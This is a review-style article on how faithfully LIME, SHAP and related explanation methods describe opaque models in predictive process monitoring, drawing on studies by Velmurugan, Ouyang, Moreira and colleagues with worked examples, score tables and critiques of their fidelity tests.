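# Catarina Moreira and colleagues on the fidelity of explanations in predictive process monitoring

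## Process predictions, explanation methods and the meaning of fidelity

Predictive process monitoring uses records of past business cases to forecast how a running case will end. For example, a bank may want to know whether a half-finished loan application will lead to a loan, or a hospital whether a sepsis patient will return to the emergency room. The records are in an event log, a table with one row for each step of each case, and a machine-learning model trained on the log makes the forecast. The most accurate models are usually opaque. They add up the outputs of many decision trees, so nobody can see from the model why it made a particular forecast. Analysts therefore often use post-hoc explanation methods, programs that take a trained model and one of its predictions and return a weight for each input feature, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the prediction. Two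 popular methods are LIME and SHAP.

From 2020 to 2024 Catarina Moreira, Mythreyi Velmurugan, Chun Ouyang, Renuka Sindhgatta and others tested whether such weights truthfully describe how the model works. Some do, but it is hard to tell in advance which. In *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found low to moderate faithfulness for both methods on three real event logs, with SHAP generally a little ahead. In *Through the looking glass*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) concluded that faithfulness depends on the types of variables and on how close to linear the model's behaviour is. They suggested that methods that run on any model may still need an expert to set them up.

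All four worked at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane when the project began. By 2023 Sindhgatta had moved to IBM Research in Bangalore and Moreira to the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). UTS (2024) described Moreira as lead research scientist of a programme on school attendance, and QUT still lists her as an adjunct associate professor of computer science. The work on explanations began with *Exploring Interpretability for Predictive Process Analytics* (Sindhgatta, Ouyang and Moreira, 2019), which used explanations to inspect process models but did not test the explanations themselves. The 2020 preprint began that testing. A shorter conference paper, *Evaluating Fidelity of Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), then dealt with fidelity alone. In June of that year, *Developing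 a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) introduced transparent models as a standard for comparison, and the 2023 journal article extended the comparison to four explanation methods. Velmurugan is the first author of all the fidelity papers named here, and the findings are the group's joint work.

### From an event log to a prediction

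Take an invented loan application, number 1042, for 15,000 euros. So far the log holds three steps.

| Case | Activity | Handled by | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1042 | Application received | Web form | 5 |
| 1042 | Call applicant | Clerk 11 | 10 |
| 1042 | Call applicant | Clerk 27 | 15 |

Each row is an event, and all the events of one case in order make up its trace. The prefix is the part of the trace that has happened so far, here of length three. To train a model, analysts cut finished cases into prefixes and pair each prefix with its known ending. Static attributes, such as the amount requested, stay the same for the whole case, while the dynamic ones, here the activity, the clerk and the duration, change from event to event.

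A classifier needs a fixed-length row of numbers, but prefixes differ in length. Bucketing solves part of this problem. Analysts can put all prefixes into a single bucket and train one classifier, or group them by length and train one classifier per group. With the second approach, a log with prefixes of one to forty steps needs forty classifiers.

The other part is encoding. Static numbers go into the row unchanged. A static category becomes one column for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest (one-hot encoding). For dynamic attributes, the group compared two schemes. Aggregate encoding summarises the steps, so application 1042 becomes one receipt, two calls, one step each for the web form, clerk 11 and clerk 27, and durations with a minimum of 5, a maximum of 15, a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. This loses the information about which clerk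 called first. Index-based encoding keeps it because every step gets its own columns (first activity, first duration, second activity and so on).

Index-based encoding can produce much wider rows than aggregate encoding. In the group's real loan log, from a Dutch financial institution, the longest index-based rows had 1,654 columns, while aggregate rows never had more than 134. Velmurugan and colleagues note that a single bucket with aggregate encoding preserves the least of the original log, and that length buckets with index-based encoding preserve the most.

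The encoded row then goes to XGBoost, an algorithm that builds decision trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their results. The group chose it because an earlier benchmark had found it the most accurate algorithm overall for predicting outcomes. Suppose the model gives application 1042 a 0.90 probability of ending without a loan.

These technical choices can introduce flaws into a model without lowering its accuracy, and Sindhgatta and colleagues used explanations to look for them. On the Dutch loan log, the six most important features of the single-bucket model were counts of activities that never occur before the fourteenth step, so all six are zero for applications with fewer than fourteen steps. LIME explained one correct forecast, made after five steps, by the absence of a cancellation so far, and the researchers doubted that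 this was a reliable ground for predicting acceptance. On a log of building-permit-style applications to Dutch municipalities, XGBoost's own importance scores revealed that the inputs included the activity whose occurrence the model had to predict. The researchers confirmed this error in the log itself. Findings that cannot be confirmed in this way depend on the explanation being accurate.

### How LIME and SHAP arrive at their weights

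LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It never looks inside the model. Given application 1042, the program creates many random variations of the encoded row, with one call in place of two, say, or a smaller amount. It runs the model on every variation, records the probabilities, and gives variations close to the original more weight than distant ones. Through these points it fits a simple linear model g by minimising

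Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the opaque model's output for the variation z, π(z) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of features in g. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME's usefulness on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME's weights for one post fell on words like "Posting" and "Host", which were left over from the message format. They also noted that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear fit. As the number of columns grows, a random sample covers less of the neighbourhood, and repeated runs can then give different weights.

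SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit fairly among the members of a team. In SHAP, the team members are the features, and the profit is the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction.

Suppose the average output is 0.50 and only two features matter, the number of calls and the amount. If the calls are fixed at two and the amount varies as it does in the log, the average output is 0.70. If only the amount is fixed, at 15,000 euros, it is 0.60. If both are fixed, it is 0.90. So the calls add 0.20 if they are fixed first and 0.30 if they are fixed second, an average of 0.25. The amount adds 0.10 if it is fixed first and 0.20 if it is fixed second, an average of 0.15. The two averages add up to 0.40,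 the difference between 0.50 and 0.90.

With M features the same averaging runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the average output with the features in S fixed, and φᵢ is the weight of feature i. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so a row of 134 columns rules out exact calculation by brute force. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain, programs either estimate the sum by methods that suit any model but involve chance, or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model, such as trees, which is much faster.

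Chen and colleagues also point out that a program can "let the amount vary" in two ways. It can draw replacement amounts from the whole log, regardless of the other features, but then it may give the model combinations that never occur in practice. Or it can draw only amounts typical of applications with two calls, but then a feature the model ignores can be given weight because it is correlated with one the model uses. The results of both methods are called Shapley values, though they can give different weights for the same prediction.

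### The same answer for different reasons

Moreira and colleagues took their two terms for fidelity from *Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values* (Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris, 2019), which dealt with surrogates, simple models trained to imitate an opaque one. External fidelity is how often the explanation implies the same prediction that the model makes. Internal fidelity is how well the explanation matches the way the model reaches its prediction.

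An explanation can have perfect external fidelity and no internal fidelity. Suppose a bank's clerks phone an applicant twice whenever the income statement is missing, and never otherwise. Model A predicts failure if there were two calls, while model B predicts failure if the statement is missing. The models agree on all 1,000 applications in a log, so B has perfect external fidelity as an explanation of A, but it has no internal fidelity because it uses a different rule. A clerk who trusted B would ask the applicant for the missing statement, but receiving it would not change A's forecast. If the bank later decided to phone everybody twice, A would predict failure for every applicant, and no one could have foreseen this from B.

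Messalas and colleagues proposed Top j Similarity, a score for this kind of difference that compares two explanations produced with Shapley values. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes the usual procedure, which is to explain the original model and the surrogate on the same inputs and average the overlap of their most important features. For models A and B, the overlap in the single most important feature is zero.

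Neither LIME nor SHAP guarantees by construction that its explanation reflects the model's actual computation. LIME's fitting error is an external test, because it compares only the outputs of the surrogate with those of the model. SHAP weights must add up to the prediction, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, but shares of 0.05 and 0.35 add up to 0.40 just as 0.25 and 0.15 do. Lundberg and Lee's other conditions single out one division, but whether it reflects the model's computation still has to be tested.

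Internal fidelity matters most to anyone who wants to act on a forecast. Velmurugan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to choose an action that lowers a predicted risk, and so has to know which features the risk model actually uses. They also look beyond external fidelity because some explanation methods, including some versions of SHAP, produce no prediction of their own to compare with the model's.

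### Choosing a test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation for explanations. In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task, such as loan officers handling actual applications with the explanations in front of them. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task, such as guessing the model's output from the explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal property that a computer can measure, and the group's fidelity tests are all of this type. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model in question, but they also allow it for methods that are not yet mature. Velmurugan and colleagues present their own work as a step towards evaluation with users, which it cannot replace.

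Internal fidelity is hard to compute because an opaque model hides the workings that the explanation should be compared with. In 2020 Velmurugan and colleagues considered three ways around this. They rejected comparing explanations for a model with those for its surrogate, because that evaluates a custom-built surrogate and they wanted to evaluate existing methods. They also decided against explaining a transparent model, such as a small decision tree, and checking the explanation's weights against the model's visible workings. Ribeiro and colleagues had tested LIME this way, but a method that does well on a simple model may still do badly on a complex one. This objection fairly limits what a good score proves, but a bad score on a simple model would still count against the method. By June 2021 the group had returned to the idea.

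The remaining option was to change the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's probability moves. If the explanation is right, the probability should move considerably. Researchers had mostly used this method on text and images, where they could delete a word or blur a patch of pixels. Deleting values from a table is not as simple, because XGBoost handles missing values itself and still returns a prediction. The group therefore kept every column and changed the values in the important ones.

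## Testing fidelity by changing the inputs

Velmurugan and colleagues ran their test, which changes the input values, on three event logs. They published the same method and scores in the 2020 preprint and the 2021 conference paper.

### From an explanation to a score

Because LIME can return different weights on each run, the researchers generated ten explanations for each forecast and kept the features that appeared most often, up to a tenth of all columns. For a loan application with 134 columns, that limit is about 13 features.

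To change a feature, the researchers first had to know which of its values the explanation marks as relevant. LIME's output includes these values. An entry such as "1 < Activity A < 3" means that the activity mattered because it occurred more than once and fewer than three times. SHAP returns only a weight, so the researchers had to infer a range by searching the test set for values of the feature that came with similar weights. If Activity A had a weight between 0.5 and 0.6 only in cases where it occurred one to three times, they took one to three as the range for a weight of 0.54.

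Next they drew a new value for each selected feature at random from outside its range and left the other columns alone. They ran the model on the altered row and noted the new probability of the outcome it had originally forecast. They did this ten times for each case and calculated

F = (1 / |X′|) · Σ |Y(x) − Y(x′)| / Y(x)

where x is the original row, X′ is the set of altered rows x′, and Y is the probability of the original forecast. Suppose Y(x) is 0.80 and four altered rows (instead of ten, to keep the sum short) give 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. The differences are 0.40, 0.20, 0 and 0.10. Divided by 0.80, they become 0.50, 0.25, 0 and 0.125, and the mean is about 0.22.

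The formula is the mean absolute percentage error, which forecasters normally use to measure how wrong a forecast was, so lower is better. Here, a higher score counts as more faithful because it means that changing the supposedly important features moved the model's prediction further. With two possible outcomes, the predicted one normally has a probability of at least 0.5, so the score stays between 0 and 1. As a rough guide to what counts as a large score, a prediction with a probability of 0.80 flips when that probability drops below 0.50, a relative change of 0.375.

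### Scores on three event logs

The Production log has 220 cases from a manufacturer, and the model had to predict whether at least one work order would be rejected. The Sepsis log covers 782 hospital patients, 16% of whom returned to the emergency room. BPIC2012 is the Dutch loan log, with 4,685 applications. The group trained XGBoost models on each log with three combinations of bucketing and encoding, and averaged the scores over all cases.

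| Buckets and encoding | Method | Production | Sepsis | BPIC2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bucket, aggregate | LIME | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| | SHAP | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Length buckets, aggregate | LIME | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| | SHAP | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Length buckets, index-based | LIME | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| | SHAP | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

SHAP scored higher than LIME in all nine comparisons, by between 0.01 and 0.15. Velmurugan and colleagues call the scores low to moderate. A score of 0.40 represents a change in probability large enough to flip a forecast of 0.80, but scores varied widely between cases. For SHAP on BPIC2012, they ranged almost evenly from low to high. In some of the better settings, Velmurugan and colleagues found that most changes in probability were quite small and that a minority of cases had pulled the average up. They mostly found no link between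 a case's score and its prefix length or initial probability, so these would have given a user little help in identifying the faithful explanations.

The group also concluded that both methods were generally least faithful with a single bucket and aggregate encoding. This holds for Production and Sepsis, though the gap for LIME on Sepsis is only 0.01. It does not hold for BPIC2012, by far the largest log, where both methods scored lowest with length buckets and index-based encoding. Most of the support comes from Production, the smallest log, where length buckets with aggregate encoding nearly doubled both scores.

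This matters in practice because an earlier benchmark found that a single bucket with aggregate encoding was the best choice for accurate forecasts. Velmurugan and colleagues warn that LIME and SHAP may therefore be hard to use unless another combination is also reasonably accurate for the log. On the Production log, a company might have to choose between accuracy and faithful explanations, but on BPIC2012 there is hardly any conflict, since SHAP's three scores lie within 0.02 of each other.

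### Why the scores may be low

Velmurugan and colleagues offer three possible causes. One is that converting an event log into a row of numbers may lose or obscure the dependencies between events and their attributes. That would explain why the combination that preserves the least of the log did badly on Production, but not why the combination that preserves the most did worst on BPIC2012.

The explanation methods themselves may also be a cause. Earlier work found that LIME's random samples often give poor results. The group adds that LIME and SHAP may both be unable to reproduce complicated dependencies between features.

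The group also suspects that the accuracy of the models may have affected the fidelity scores. On BPIC2012, both the scores and the models' accuracy rose with prefix length, and the rise in scores was clearest for LIME. Perhaps LIME could not fit a good linear model to an inaccurate one. This would be a problem for users, who want forecasts as early in a case as possible and need the explanations to be right then too.

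The Sepsis results do not fit this account. The index-based Sepsis models have the highest scores in the table, 0.51 for LIME and 0.56 for SHAP, but were right on only 45.8% of the test cases. Velmurugan and colleagues say these models make near-random predictions for unfamiliar cases. If so, almost any change to the row could have changed the output, and the high scores may reflect the models' erratic behavior more than the quality of the explanations.

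The experiment cannot separate the three causes, because the logs, encodings and model accuracy all varied together. The group proposed repeating the test on simpler tables and with other kinds of model.

### Problems with the test itself

Changing about 13 features independently can produce a case that could never occur. In application 1042 the three steps took 10 minutes on average and 15 at most. If the test replaces the average with 40 and leaves the maximum at 15, the row describes an impossible application. XGBoost still returns a probability for it, but the training data contained no such rows, so the result may be poor evidence of how the model treats real applications.

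Velmurugan and colleagues suspected something of this kind and suggested changing the event log instead of the encoded row. They had chosen the row because both the model and the explanation methods take it as input. But changing the log has its own difficulties, as Stevens and De Smedt (2022) point out in *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction*. If the researcher only shuffles the original values, summaries such as the mean stay the same. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) offer a stricter solution in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*. They generate alternatives with a simulator of the process and consider only sequences of steps that the process could produce.

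The number of changed features also differs between settings. With index-based encoding, BPIC2012 rows have between 11 and 1,654 columns, so a tenth is about one feature for the shortest rows and 165 for the longest. Changing 165 features will usually alter a model's prediction more than changing one, however good the explanation is. With length buckets, this alone could account for some of the rise in scores at longer prefixes, which Moreira and colleagues attributed to better models.

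A true explanation can also score badly if several conditions are each enough to produce the same forecast. Suppose a model forecasts failure if there were two calls or if clerk 27 handled a step, and application 1042 meets both conditions. An explanation that puts all its weight on the calls correctly identifies something the model uses, but it scores zero because changing the number of calls doesn't change the forecast while clerk 27 is still in the row. Yaacov and colleagues call this over-determination and illustrate it with a road accident in which the victim has a catastrophic head injury and a ruptured aorta, either of which would have been fatal.

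Changing many features at once partly solves this problem, because both reasons may be in the top tenth, but it also creates more impossible cases. In the theory of causation that Yaacov and colleagues use, each of the two injuries counts as part of the cause, with a responsibility of one half, because both have to be absent for the victim to survive.

The formula also ignores the direction of a change. In the worked example, the rise from 0.80 to 0.90 added about 0.03 to the score. If the explanation lists the calls as a reason to expect failure, and changing them makes failure more likely, this is evidence against the explanation, but the score goes up. Taking absolute values makes some sense, since an explanation can include features that count against the forecast, and changing those should raise the probability. But a better test would compare the direction of each change with the sign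 of the weight. The sizes of the weights within the top tenth don't affect the result either. Two explanations that select the same features and ranges get the same expected score even if they give the most weight to different features.

Another weakness of the comparison between LIME and SHAP is that LIME supplied its own ranges, while the researchers constructed the ones for SHAP. A feature's SHAP weight can depend on the other features in the case, so the same value may have a large weight in one case and a small one in another. Some of SHAP's lead of 0.01 to 0.15 could come from how the researchers built the ranges. They themselves questioned the assumption that a value just outside a range no longer has the effect the explanation describes.

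Perhaps the most serious gap is that neither paper reports how far the probability moves when the researchers change a random tenth of the features. SHAP's 0.41 on BPIC2012 would be a good result if random changes gave 0.10, but if they gave 0.40, the explanations would be almost worthless by this measure. Without this baseline, the scores allow a cautious comparison of methods on the same model, but they do not show how faithful either method is.

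### The group's later guidelines

*Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, a review by Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), also raises several of these concerns. It covers 65 studies, selected from 11,884 search results, that evaluated explanations of individual predictions on tabular data. The reviewers identified 20 separate criteria for a good explanation in these studies. They renamed internal fidelity "internal correctness" because researchers had used words such as fidelity and faithfulness for several different things.

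The review describes the perturbation test more strictly than the group had applied it in 2020. For an explanation to be correct, changing the features it marks as important should change the prediction more than changing those it marks as unimportant. The original score did not include this comparison. The guidelines allow the test for methods that point to specific features, such as feature weights or rules, but not for methods that only plot how the output varies with a feature.

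Velmurugan and colleagues consider perturbation the most practical way to test internal correctness in real applications. Comparing explanations with a transparent model is of little use there, because a company with a transparent model does not need post-hoc explanations. Some researchers instead compare a fast method with a full calculation of Shapley values, but the full calculation can take too much time or computing power, and anyone who accepts it as definitive does not need another method.

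But the review also casts doubt on perturbation tests. Two studies by other researchers, one on sewer overflows and one on maritime data, had found that the results depend on the size and kind of changes the researcher makes. A score may therefore reflect the settings of the test as much as the explanation. In its discussion, the review even suggests that testing internal correctness in real-world settings may be impossible, because the result depends on every part of the system that produces the prediction.

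In one of the review's examples, a hypothetical company wants to know whether the features in an explanation of a process forecast are enough to produce the forecast, and whether the model would make the same forecast without them. The reviewers found no established procedure for answering either question on time series, which event logs resemble. They suggest that the company test internal correctness instead, but in a real application that again means perturbing the inputs.

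The review also raises an objection that particularly affects SHAP. LIME's weights measure a feature's importance to the model near the case, while SHAP's weights measure how far the feature shifted the prediction from the average. If the calls on an application took a typical ten minutes, their duration may have a SHAP weight close to zero, even though a duration of sixty minutes would flip the forecast. LIME can give the duration a different weight without either method being wrong. Existing tests generally treat the two methods as if they measured the same thing, and Velmurugan and colleagues list this as a problem for future research.

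### What later studies of process models found

Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison with unimportant features in *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*. They used SHAP to explain LSTM models, neural networks that read the steps of a case in order. They used two logs, one from a loan process (BPIC2017) and one from a Dutch municipality (BPIC2015), and all prefixes had 30 steps. The researchers replaced the most important 40% of each prefix with average values from 100 randomly chosen training cases and measured the relative change in the output. Then they kept that 40% unchanged and replaced the rest.

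They did this for explanations that weight each step separately and for explanations that give one weight to a whole segment of related steps. In the table, class 0 and class 1 are the two possible forecasts. The model's output starts near 0 for class 0 and closer to 1 for class 1.

| Log and forecast | Steps: important part changed | Steps: unimportant part changed | Segments: important part changed | Segments: unimportant part changed |
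|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPIC2017, class 0 | 0.909 | 0.525 | 1.278 | 0.233 |
| BPIC2017, class 1 | 0.832 | 0.005 | 0.769 | 0.008 |
| BPIC2015, class 0 | 2.140 | 0.311 | 2.154 | 0.242 |
| BPIC2015, class 1 | 0.973 | 0.004 | 0.972 | 0.007 |

For class 1, changing the important steps almost wiped out the forecast, while changing the other steps had almost no effect, although they made up more of the prefix. This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a single score could give.

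The results for class 0 are less clear. On BPIC2017, changing the supposedly unimportant steps still produced a score of 0.525, higher than most of the group's 2020 scores for important features. The two tests use different models and different kinds of change, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a score of around 0.5 clearly means little without a control. Some class 0 scores exceed 1 because the output starts so low that a rise from 0.05 to 0.15, for example, counts as a change of 2. The group's own test avoids this inflation because it uses the probability of whichever outcome the model forecast. The class 0 scores also varied widely from case to case.

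Sahatova and colleagues conclude that all their explanations are faithful, and that weights for single steps are slightly more faithful than weights for segments. Their test still uses impossible cases, because a stretch of average values is not a sequence of steps that anybody carried out.

Stevens and De Smedt had earlier tested fidelity differently, using seven types of model and thirteen datasets. They replaced the values of one attribute at a time with other values chosen at random, and ranked the attributes by how much the model's error grew. They then calculated how well this ranking agreed with the explanation's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On the permit log of one Dutch municipality, SHAP reached 0.45 for XGBoost and 0.34 for a random forest, another model made of many trees. For the neural networks they used attention weights, which the network computes while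 making its forecast. These reached 0.40 for an LSTM and −0.07 for a convolutional network. SHAP's ranking for XGBoost agreed better than the LSTM's attention weights on nine of the thirteen datasets, and better than the convolutional network's on twelve. Stevens and De Smedt found this counterintuitive because attention, unlike SHAP, is part of the network.

They also report that more accurate models tend to have less faithful explanations. As in the group's test, however, a low score does not prove that an explanation is false. They included logistic regression, a transparent model whose coefficients are the actual weights in its formula, and on the permit log these coefficients scored only 0.47. The coefficients cannot be wrong about the formula's weights, so the low score must come from the difference between a coefficient and the effect of scrambling a column. For instance, if several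 columns carry the same information, scrambling one of them may have little effect.

In response, other researchers have looked for alternatives to LIME and SHAP. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) proposes a network that produces an explanation along with its forecast, on the grounds that post-hoc methods lack faithfulness and are sensitive to cases unlike the training data. Yaacov and colleagues consider LIME and SHAP poorly suited to process data, in which many features are strongly correlated. On 22 datasets, their causal method generally gave shorter and more stable explanations than LIME and SHAP, but they did not compare fidelity. Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke (2025) review the whole field in *Interpretable and explainable machine learning methods for predictive process monitoring* and still count "missing evaluation evidence" among its gaps.

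## Testing explanations against models whose workings are known

The group could not tell whether the low scores on event logs came from the explanations, the test or the data. In the June 2021 preprint, Velmurugan and colleagues therefore returned to transparent models, which they had set aside in 2020. They also replaced event logs with simpler tables, such as census records, medical measurements and house prices, in which each row is independent of the others, so the results apply to process predictions only indirectly.

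### Precision and recall

One of the tables holds eight measurements per patient, and a decision tree uses them to predict diabetes by checking one feature after another. For one patient the tree checked only two features. The glucose level was below 127.5 and the patient had had more than five pregnancies, so the tree predicted diabetes. Glucose and pregnancies are therefore the true features of this prediction. Suppose an explanation lists glucose, age and blood pressure. One of its three features is true, so its precision is 1/3. It includes one of the two true features, so its recall is 1/2. If T is the set of true features and E the set in the explanation,

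Precision = |T ∩ E| / |E|  and  Recall = |T ∩ E| / |T|

Ribeiro and colleagues had measured only recall in their own test of LIME. But an explanation that lists every column has perfect recall, so precision is also needed to detect listed columns that the model doesn't use.

The preprint describes a study in three phases. In the first, the researchers trained decision trees on six datasets and measured the precision and recall of explanations from two methods. Both methods did well, with precision above 0.8 on every dataset and recall between 0.76 and 1.00. In the second phase, the researchers used the same trees to tune a perturbation test, for example to decide how many features to change. In the third, they applied the tuned test to XGBoost models.

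### Changes inside and outside a range

The tuned test produces two scores, and higher is better for both. Suppose an explanation marks glucose levels from 100 to 127 as relevant to a prediction. If the explanation is right, moving to another value inside the range should change the prediction little, and moving to a value just outside should change it more. The supporting score is 1 minus the average relative change in the output for values inside the range. The contrary score is the average relative change for values just outside.

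For the diabetes XGBoost model, LIME had a supporting score of 0.81 and a contrary score of 0.50, while SHAP had 0.90 and 0.12. SHAP also had the higher supporting score and the lower contrary score on the other two classification datasets. Velmurugan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the methods, but the changes based on SHAP may simply have moved the model's output less, which raises the supporting score and lowers the contrary score. On the diabetes data, they moved it by about 10% inside the range and 12% outside, so it made little difference whether a change was inside the range. For LIME, the figures were 19% and 50%. As in 2020, the researchers had to construct SHAP's ranges themselves, so the ranges may be at fault rather than SHAP's weights.

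All the regression models, which predict a number such as a house price, had a supporting score of exactly 1 and a contrary score of exactly 0 with both methods. The group says this happened because a tree can return only one fixed value per leaf (the end point of a path), and the changes were probably too small to move a case to another leaf. If the output stays the same, the relative change is 0, so the supporting score is 1 − 0 = 1 and the contrary score is 0, whatever the explanation contains. Random weights would get the same scores if the resulting changes also left the output unchanged. The perfect supporting scores therefore don't show that the ranges are correct, though Velmurugan and colleagues take them as a sign that they are.

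It is also surprising that no change had any visible effect. The XGBoost model of students' marks has 10,540 split points, and the test changed all features except those with the lowest weights. Some of these changes should have crossed a split point, so an error in the procedure is another possibility.

### Four methods on fourteen datasets

For the 2023 article, Velmurugan and colleagues used only transparent models, but many more of them. They trained a decision tree on each of 14 datasets. They also trained a linear regression on the seven datasets with a number to predict, and a logistic regression and a Naïve Bayes classifier on the seven with two classes. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Naïve Bayes calculates how typical each feature's value is of each class, and multiplies the results as if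 the features were independent.

In addition to LIME and SHAP, they tested two methods that were not designed to produce feature weights. LINDA-BN (Local Interpretation-Driven Abstract Bayesian Network) draws a network of dependencies between the features and the prediction. ACV (Active Coalition of Variables) looks for the smallest set of features that is enough to keep the prediction the same with high probability. LINDA-BN works only on classifiers, so the 35 models gave 126 combinations of dataset, model and method.

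For a tree, the true features are again those on the decision path. The other models use every column, so the researchers kept only the features whose importance lay in the top 5% of the range between the smallest and largest values. If importance runs from 0 to 0.40, only features with at least 0.38 count. The researchers applied the same rule to the weights from LIME, SHAP and LINDA-BN, after averaging five explanations of each prediction.

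They also compared the complete feature rankings using Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that adjusts for ties. It is based on the number of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite orders. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

On the Adult Income dataset, where the models use census data to predict whether a person earns above a threshold, the results depend heavily on the model.

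| Model | Measure | LIME | SHAP | LINDA-BN | ACV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Precision | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| | Recall | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression | Precision | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| | Recall | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Naïve Bayes | Precision | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
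| | Recall | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

On one dataset, LIME is perfectly precise for logistic regression and nearly useless for Naïve Bayes, while SHAP does much better on Naïve Bayes than on logistic regression. The pattern mostly holds on the other datasets. For logistic regression, LIME was more precise than SHAP on six of the seven datasets and tied on the last. For Naïve Bayes, SHAP was more precise on five, tied on one and was 0.01 less precise on one. Velmurugan and colleagues conclude that no method is the most faithful overall. They also conclude that it is hard to choose one without knowing the type of model, which is a problem for methods promoted as able to run on any model.

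### Why LIME failed on Naïve Bayes

The group's explanation is that LIME fits a straight line to effects that may be curved. Their version of Naïve Bayes assumes that each feature's values follow a bell curve within each class. A medium glucose level may then be typical of one class, while low and high levels are not, so the effect of glucose rises and then falls. A linear model cannot represent this, and it may give unimportant features larger coefficients to make up for the poor fit, in which case the coefficients no longer measure importance.

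The researchers expected LIME to do better with categorical features, because it varies them less. The linear regression results support this. LIME had perfect precision and recall on two datasets with only categorical features, but its precision fell to 0.40 and 0.43 on two with only continuous ones. The Naïve Bayes results contradict the article's statement that LIME was generally least precise on the Breast Cancer and Diabetes data, which are entirely continuous. Its precision was 0.41 and 0.64 on those datasets, but only 0.06 on both the Mushroom data, which are entirely categorical, and the COMPAS data, which are mixed. The type of feature therefore does not explain where LIME failed, though curved relationships may be part of the problem.

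### LINDA-BN and ACV

Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020) describe their own program, LINDA-BN, in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*. The program makes 300 slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and learns a Bayesian network from the results, which is a diagram with arrows showing which variables depend on which. If nearly all the copies get the same prediction, the case lies well inside one of the model's decision regions, and the user can have more confidence in the prediction. Mixed predictions mean that the case is near a boundary.

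To get weights from this network, Velmurugan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the prediction changed when they entered a feature's value. The resulting rankings were close to random, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.13. Recall was often high because, when small alterations don't change the prediction, all features have nearly the same weight and almost all of them pass the 5% cut-off. For all three Nursery models, LINDA-BN had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.04. An explanation gets these scores if it lists all 27 columns of the Nursery data and only one is a true feature, since 1/27 is about 0.04.

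The group replies that LINDA-BN was meant to show dependencies and help users judge a prediction, and that reducing the network to a list of weights discards most of that information. This is a fair defence against the 2023 scores, but the evidence that LINDA-BN serves its original purpose is also mixed. On the diabetes test data, Moreira and colleagues found the high-confidence pattern for 76% of the correct positive predictions and 96% of the correct negative ones. But they also found it for 57% of the false positives and 86% of the false negatives, which suggests that a case can lie well inside the wrong decision region.

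ACV trains a random forest to imitate the model and then explains the forest. The forest reproduced the models' predictions fairly well (high external fidelity), yet ACV's precision was 0.00 for three of the seven linear regressions (low internal fidelity). ACV also scores badly whenever it finds no sufficient set and returns nothing. Velmurugan and colleagues suggest using the forest as the predictive model instead, since ACV would then be explaining the model that makes the predictions.

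### Low recall on decision trees

The 2023 article concludes that LIME and SHAP usually list relevant features but miss many other relevant ones. For decision trees, much of this follows from how the researchers made the two lists they compared. The true list contains every feature on the decision path, while the explanation's list contains only those in the top 5% of the weight range, which is often a single feature. If the path has five features and the explanation lists one, recall cannot exceed 0.20, even if the explanation gives all five the highest weights in the right order. SHAP's precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.19 on the Adult Income tree are about what a perfect explanation would get under this rule.

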